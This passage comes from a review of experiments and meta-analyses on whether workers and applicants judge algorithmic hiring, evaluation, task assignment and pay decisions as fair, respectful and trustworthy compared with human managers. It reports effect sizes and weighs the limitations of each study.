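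The second study dealt with much of that problem. All 195 participants had been through an interview with both AI and human evaluators, and Chun and colleagues randomly assigned them to describe either the AI part or the human part before rating the evaluation. The average rating for respect was 3.80 among those who described the AI part and 4.30 among those who described the human part. The difference in lack of bias was smaller, with averages of 3.68 for AI and 3.96 for humans.

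The other two studies were scenario experiments about performance reviews. In one, 403 people imagined that either they or an employee named Jason had received a report from an algorithm or a manager. The algorithm scored lower than the manager on respect, by 0.98 points when people imagined themselves and 0.92 when they imagined Jason. The similarity of these gaps supports Lee's decision to ask about other people, such as Chris and Jayln, at least for judgments about respect.

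In the last study, 198 people compared AI with a senior executive who was not their direct supervisor. The gap in respect shrank to 0.45 points, and the difference in bias was no longer significant. Participants thought the AI gave less consideration to their individual characteristics, and this belief statistically accounted for much of the gap in respect. The belief resembles the one about context that Newman and colleagues studied, so the two explanations may describe the same complaint, since a person who feels reduced to a number can find that both inaccurate and insulting.

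Across the four studies, people rated the algorithm lower than the human on respect (effect size 0.75) and on lack of bias (0.35). Chun and colleagues found that the gap in respect remained when they held ratings of bias constant, while the gap in bias disappeared or reversed when they held respect constant. They concluded that disrespect is the more basic problem. That conclusion is less secure than the difference in effect sizes, because the two ratings were closely related and the questions about bias were less consistent with one another in every study. Lower consistency by itself makes a measure's gap more likely to disappear when a related measure is held constant.

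The real interviews are also relevant to the objection that scenarios exaggerate people's dislike of AI. People who had faced an AI interviewer rated it close to 4 out of 5 for respect, while those who imagined an algorithmic performance report rated it 2.6, but the situations differ too much for a direct comparison. The gap between AI and human ratings was about as large for the remembered interviews in the first study (effect size 0.85) as for the imagined reports (0.82).

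### When people learn the outcome

Esch and colleagues varied the outcome of the decision, which Lee's hiring and evaluation scenarios had left open. They asked 929 people in Germany to take part in four simulated allocations, of tasks at work, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences and waited while the system supposedly collected those of 40 others. They then learned whether the AI had given them what they wanted, a result the researchers had set at random. Some participants received a short explanation of the decision, some a long technical one and some none.

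The outcome was the strongest predictor of every rating, including fairness, trust and willingness to use the system. People who got the outcome they wanted also considered the procedure fairer, though it was the same for everyone. The explanations made no overall difference, which fits the earlier finding from Newman and colleagues' interview experiment that more detail did not improve people's views of an algorithm.

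The type of task still mattered. Before learning anything about the decision, participants rated each task from 0 ("entirely human task") to 100 ("entirely mechanical task"). The more mechanical they rated a task, the fairer and more trustworthy they found the AI. Esch and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 1,300 for the link between task type and trust, meaning that the data are about 1,300 times more probable if the link exists than if it does not. This is very strong evidence that the link exists, but it does not measure how large the link is.

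The four tasks had similar average ratings on the scale, between 44 and 50, but individual ratings of the same task varied widely. This challenges Lee's method of labeling a task once for everybody. It also means that Esch and colleagues did not really vary task type experimentally. People who are comfortable with AI may both call a task mechanical and trust the AI that performs it, without one judgment causing the other.

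An AI made the decision in every version, so there are no ratings of a human manager for comparison. The results show that people resent an AI that disappoints them, but they would probably also resent a manager who did.

Choi and Chao's 2024 experiments compared how people judged favorable and unfavorable decisions made by a human or an AI. In one, 177 business students in Asia imagined a dispute with another intern over who deserved credit for a project and a job offer. Either a human resources manager or an AI system settled it. When the decision favored the participant, the fairness ratings of the two did not differ significantly. When it went against the participant, both ratings fell, but the AI's fell less and was 0.72 points higher on the 7-point scale. Among 421 American adults who imagined a dispute over a bonus, the AI's advantage after an unfavorable decision was 0.53 points.

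Another of their experiments used a decision with a small real consequence. They asked 218 students to click on dots as quickly as possible, then told all of them that their performance was unsatisfactory and that they had to do five more practice rounds. Students who thought an AI had judged them considered the judge fairer than those who thought a research assistant had. Lee would call evaluating a person a human-skill task, but this evaluation rested on something easy to count. The result suggests that algorithms need not seem less fair than humans at judging people when performance is measured in numbers. However, every student received bad news, which could also explain the result.

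Choi and Chao's published analysis does not quite establish that a reminder about AI's biases weakened the AI's advantage, because their coding compares each group with the average of all three. Their figures imply that the AI scored about 0.29 points above the manager without the reminder and 0.16 points above with it. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size between the two gaps.

In Newman and colleagues' experiment on promotions and layoffs, people found the algorithm less fair in both cases, so bad news does not always favor the algorithm. Those participants were judging how a company treated other people, while Choi and Chao's were imagining their own loss. Choi and Chao note that in earlier research on applications, people preferred a human decision when they were accepted but had no such preference when they were rejected. They suspect that applicants, who hope to gain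 something new, react differently from employees, who could lose something they have. If so, telling Lee's participants that Alex was rejected might have closed the gap in hiring without reversing it.

A dispute between colleagues also gives a manager an obvious opportunity to take sides. Grading may also allow favoritism. In *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?*, college students considered AI fairer than teachers, mainly because they thought its workings were more transparent. H1, which was based on the algorithm having no favorites, may therefore hold for people who have just had a decision go against them and are looking for a reason, even though it failed for people who did not know the outcome.

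## Pooled analyses and experiments with real work

Scenario experiments have produced very different estimates of how much people prefer human managers. The effect size for fairness was 0.11 in Newman and colleagues' survey of university employees and about 2.4 for evaluation in Lee's experiment. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate an average effect and identify which conditions make it larger or smaller. Other researchers have observed people whose work or pay actually depended on the decision.

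### Personnel decisions in 53 studies

*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants. Each study compared an algorithm with a human in decisions about applicants or employees, mostly using hypothetical scenarios. All the studies appeared between 2019 and 2025, so Lee's 2018 experiment is not among them. People rated the algorithms lower on fairness and trust, and found organizations that used them less attractive.

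Moritz's doctoral dissertation, *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions* (2025), contains an earlier version with detailed results. Using an algorithm had an average correlation of -.13 with perceived fairness and -.20 with trust. These correspond to effect sizes of about 0.26 and 0.41, far below the values from Lee's experiment. (Conversions and intervals in this section are not from the papers unless the text says otherwise.) The largest correlation, -.21, was for "interactional justice", which covers respectful treatment and adequate explanations. That fits Chun and colleagues' finding that people see algorithmic evaluation as disrespectful.

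The effects vary a lot around the averages. Based on the spread Moritz reports, about 95 percent of the true effects on fairness should lie between a disadvantage of 1.5 for the algorithm and an advantage of 0.7. Lee's result for hiring, a disadvantage of about 1.2, falls inside that range, but her result for evaluation does not.

Lee's main claim was that the task explains such variation. The team compared job interviews, screening of applications and career development, and had predicted, citing Lee, that reactions to screening would be milder. The average correlations were -.17 for interviews, -.15 for screening and -.18 for career development, and the differences were not significant (p = .29). The published abstract lists task type among the conditions examined, but not among those found to matter.

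This is weak evidence against Lee, because the test had no category for assigning or scheduling work. The team treated résumé screening as a mechanical task, but Lee had classed it as a human-skill task. By her definitions, all three categories probably involve human-skill tasks, for which she would expect people to prefer a manager. Moritz also acknowledges that the tasks may have been too similar.

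The average correlation varied with the degree of automation. It was -.16 when the algorithm decided alone and -.04 when it supported a human decision. Lee tested only algorithms that decided alone, the less popular arrangement.

### A rule about capability and personal treatment

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the conflicting findings. They argued that people prefer AI to a human only if the AI seems more capable and the task doesn't seem to need personal treatment. They tested this on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, covering medicine, shopping, news and other fields as well as work. Coders rated each decision context on both conditions.

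The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* includes a version of the analysis that divides the contexts at the median ratings. The table shows the average effect sizes from that version. Positive numbers mean that people preferred AI.

| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.20 | -0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | -0.70 | -0.40 |

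Lee's distinction is closer to this rule than it may appear, because her pilot test already measured perceived capability. Qin and colleagues add that capability isn't enough. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* explains that a recruiter may regard ranking résumés as an impersonal job that AI does better, while applicants dislike having AI do it because their applications feel personal.

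Lee thought people might stop caring who made hiring decisions once software was as good as humans at judging applicants. But by Qin and colleagues' rule, applicants would continue to object to software for as long as they wanted someone to consider them individually.

The supplement also contains a test closer to Lee's description of the two kinds of task. Thirteen coders rated 93 decision contexts on how much logical reasoning and how much emotion they involved. These ratings did not identify the contexts in which people preferred AI. The average effect was -0.17 for logical, unemotional contexts, where Lee's distinction suggests algorithms should do best, and 0.03 for emotional contexts with little logic. The second figure comes from only 13 samples, and logical reasoning is not quite the same as processing quantitative data. Still, people's beliefs about what AI can do seem to predict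 their reactions better than a general description of the task does.

Qin and colleagues' evidence shares a weakness with Lee's pilot. Coders may have judged AI less capable in a given context because they disliked the idea of using it there. If so, the ratings partly reflect the preference they are meant to explain. The pooled studies also include Lee's experiment, so the analysis isn't an independent check on her results.

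### Whether resistance is fading

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analyzed 440 effects from two decades of experiments on consumers' reactions to AI, with 76,142 participants. The average effect size was -0.21, a small preference for humans. Reactions became less negative over time and averaged close to zero in the most recent years. The change was clearest for judgments of performance and competence.

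This fits Lee's prediction about changing tasks and the idea that doubts about competence fade sooner than feelings of indignity. But these were consumers, who can usually take their business elsewhere, and the 2024 studies didn't simply repeat the 2010 ones with new participants. Researchers may have switched to studying products that people like better. In the Swiss surveys by Baumann and colleagues, which asked the same questions in 2022 and 2023, support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose. A proper test would repeat Lee's four scenarios with new participants every few years.

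Zehnle and colleagues also found smaller effects in more realistic studies, which supports the objection that imagined situations exaggerate people's dislike of AI. Experiments with real work are therefore especially useful.

### Assigning work

In a laboratory study published in 2017, Lee and Baykal found that people considered an algorithm's division of a task less fair than a human one. In warehouse experiments, by contrast, Bai, Dai and colleagues found that workers considered assignments fairer when they seemed to come from an algorithm (*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, 2022).

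The first of these experiments took place in 2019 in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, where workers use order lists to collect products. According to the Olin Blog (2021), it lasted 15 days, and the researchers randomly assigned 50 workers to receive their lists from either an algorithm or a person. McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* reports that the algorithm group worked 15.56 to 17.86 percent more efficiently. The difference persisted after the first day, so novelty alone doesn't explain it. Bai and colleagues replicated the main results with other warehouse workers, and in online experiments Americans also rated algorithmic assignment as fairer.

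In Lee's 2018 experiment, people rated the algorithm no fairer than the manager at assigning work. One explanation for the difference is that the manager in her factory scenario had little room for favoritism, because data on past failures determined which part Chris had to check. A warehouse worker, by contrast, may suspect that the person handing out lists gives the easy ones to friends. In Lee and Baykal's study, the alternative to the algorithm was a discussion in which people could say what they wanted.

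Bai attributes the higher productivity to greater perceived fairness. But the researchers randomized the apparent source of the assignments, not the workers' beliefs about fairness, so something else about dealing with a machine could have made people faster. The experiment had 50 workers, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

Algorithmic assignment can also reduce output. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly assigned analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency to receive lists of cases from either managers or an algorithm. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower among analysts with the algorithm's lists. Here the lists could differ, and the managers used their discretion in matching cases to analysts, so they may have applied useful knowledge. The result measures how well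 the whole system worked, and doesn't show whether the analysts felt unfairly treated.

### Choosing who decides on a hire

Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, let people choose between a manager and an algorithm and paid them according to the result. They recruited 744 Americans online as workers and another 754 as managers. Workers solved visual puzzles, counted zeros in grids of numbers, and then did a "job task" that mixed the two. A manager or an algorithm would later compare pairs of workers and hire the one who seemed likely to do better at the job task. Workers earned 50 pence if they were hired, and a manager could earn £2 for hiring the better worker.

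In the basic version, 47 percent of workers chose the algorithm. With about 250 people in that group, the 95 percent interval is roughly 41 to 53 percent, so the workers may have had no overall preference. In Lee's hiring scenario, by contrast, the manager had a large advantage in fairness and trust. But the workers in this experiment were choosing who would compare two test scores and a person's gender, with no personal statement to assess. By Lee's own reasoning, that decision was fairly mechanical.

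Workers also considered their own interests, and those who were more confident in their performance were more likely to choose the algorithm. When the researchers removed gender from the algorithm's calculations and told workers so, 59 percent chose it. Showing them the formula made no significant difference, which is consistent with the scenario studies in which explanations did little to improve people's views of an algorithm.

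Managers were more reluctant, and only 34 percent let the algorithm decide for them. The algorithm picked the better worker 67 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for managers. After managers were told how well they had chosen, the share who delegated rose to 50 percent. Much of their resistance therefore came from overconfidence in their own judgment. Lee's experiment could not detect this overconfidence because her participants judged somebody else's manager.

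*The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025) describes a similar result from two paid experiments by Fumagalli and colleagues (2022). Workers thought human recruiters were more biased and made more mistakes than algorithmic ones, but they had no clear overall preference for either.

### Interviews for real jobs

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested AI interviewers on people applying for real customer service jobs in the Philippines that paid about $280 to $435 a month. Between March and June 2025, a recruitment company randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. The agent said it was an AI at the start of the call, and it told applicants that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the hiring decision.

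Of applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73 percent received a job offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those assigned to a human. The applicants assigned to the AI were also more likely to start the job and to remain in it for a month. Of the company's recruiters who were surveyed, 61 percent had predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

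Applicants who answered a survey rated the AI and human interviews about equally fair (p = 0.68). This similarity is more informative than it would be with groups as small as Lee's, because about 1,800 respondents had been assigned to the AI and 350 to a human. If nearly all of them answered the fairness question, the data rule out an average gap larger than about 0.15 standard deviations in either direction. People found the AI less natural to talk to, but only 3.3 percent felt it had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0 percent for human recruiters.

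There are reasons to think the survey was too favorable to the AI. Only 14 percent of the applicants invited to take it completed it, and those who disliked the interview may have been less likely to respond. In the AI group, 5 percent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7 percent encountered technical problems. Applicants may also have given positive answers to improve their chances, though the researchers found no sign of this when they compared surveys sent before and after the hiring decision. (After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment company.)

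When applicants could choose, 78 percent chose the AI, including 82 percent of those applying remotely and 69 percent of those who came to an office. Some probably chose it for convenience, because it could interview them immediately. The procedure also favored the AI, which called remote applicants who did not choose in time, explained how it worked and then asked for their choice. Applicants who chose the AI therefore did not necessarily think it was fairer.

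This experiment challenges the belief that applicants will resent talking to a machine, but it doesn't directly contradict Lee. Her participants judged an algorithm that selected applicants by itself, while in the Philippines humans made every hiring decision. Moritz and colleagues found that people object much less when a human keeps the decision, so we would expect a small gap here. A closer test would let the AI make the final decision for a random half of the applicants and tell those applicants so. The jobs were also entry-level, with structured interviews, and Jabarian cautions in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that current voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles.

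### Evaluation and pay

A workplace field experiment gives some support to Lee's finding on evaluation, where her gap was largest. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (2021) reports the experiment, which separated the effect of using AI for performance feedback from the effect of telling employees about it. AI analysis improved the feedback and made employees more productive, but disclosing that the feedback came from AI made them less productive. The disclosure effect is close to what Lee wanted to isolate, but her scenarios could not capture the effect of using AI.

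Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, created a small workplace in the video game Minecraft. They gave 382 players three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated the worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents respectively. Workers then rated how fair the evaluation was, and they reported their motivation before each new attempt.

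The managers were skilled human players, humans who received an AI's recommendation, or one of two AI systems. One AI followed rules about how quickly a worker progressed toward the pickaxe, and the other had learned from people's ratings of gameplay videos. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents per round, the rule-based AI 18 cents and the video-trained AI 11 cents. Workers under the rule-based AI did not report significantly lower fairness or motivation than those under human managers, but workers under the video-trained AI reported less of both.

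Dong and colleagues conclude that an AI manager can pay people less without provoking them, because its judgments cause weaker emotional reactions. This resembles H3, Lee's rejected hypothesis that algorithmic decisions evoke less emotion. Workers who received a worse rating than they expected perceived less fairness than those who received the rating they expected, but this gap was less than half as large under the rule-based AI as under a human. The gap was not significantly smaller when a human delivered ratings based partly on the AI's recommendations. The researchers measured fairness and motivation rather than emotion, so their explanation about emotion is an inference.

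Much of the result could simply reflect that the rule-based AI was not significantly more likely than human managers to rate workers below their own assessment. It rated 88 percent of performances as intermediate, and 61 percent of workers had described themselves that way. It paid less largely because it almost never rated anyone as advanced. Workers also could not talk to one another, so they could not discover that human managers were more generous. The video-trained AI did downgrade workers more often, and they considered it less fair.

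The workers did not dislike algorithmic evaluation as strongly as Lee's participants did. They were evaluated on progress in a game, which software can count, while Jayln's evaluation depended on the content and tone of his conversations. Students in Choi and Chao's dot-clicking experiment, whose output could also be counted, found the AI judge fairer. These results suggest that Lee's category of work evaluation is too broad, and that people may accept an algorithm that measures output but object to one that interprets behavior.

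Ratings may also fail to predict effort, so an employer who relied on a fairness survey could miss a decline. In an online experiment by Strobel, a manager either reviewed a worker's performance before deciding on a bonus or set a threshold in advance for an automated process to apply. Workers chose to provide significantly less effort under the automated process, although their ratings of fairness and trust did not differ significantly. They also expected the bonus to require different levels of performance under the two processes.

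Dismissals can produce a different reaction. In a laboratory experiment by Corgnet (2023), which Strobel summarizes, either a human or an algorithm decided which of two workers to dismiss. Dismissed workers tended to react more negatively when a human had made the decision, although this depended on the task. This agrees with Choi and Chao's results on unfavorable decisions. Workers who kept their jobs generally performed better when a human had selected them, but the difference was not significant for most tasks.
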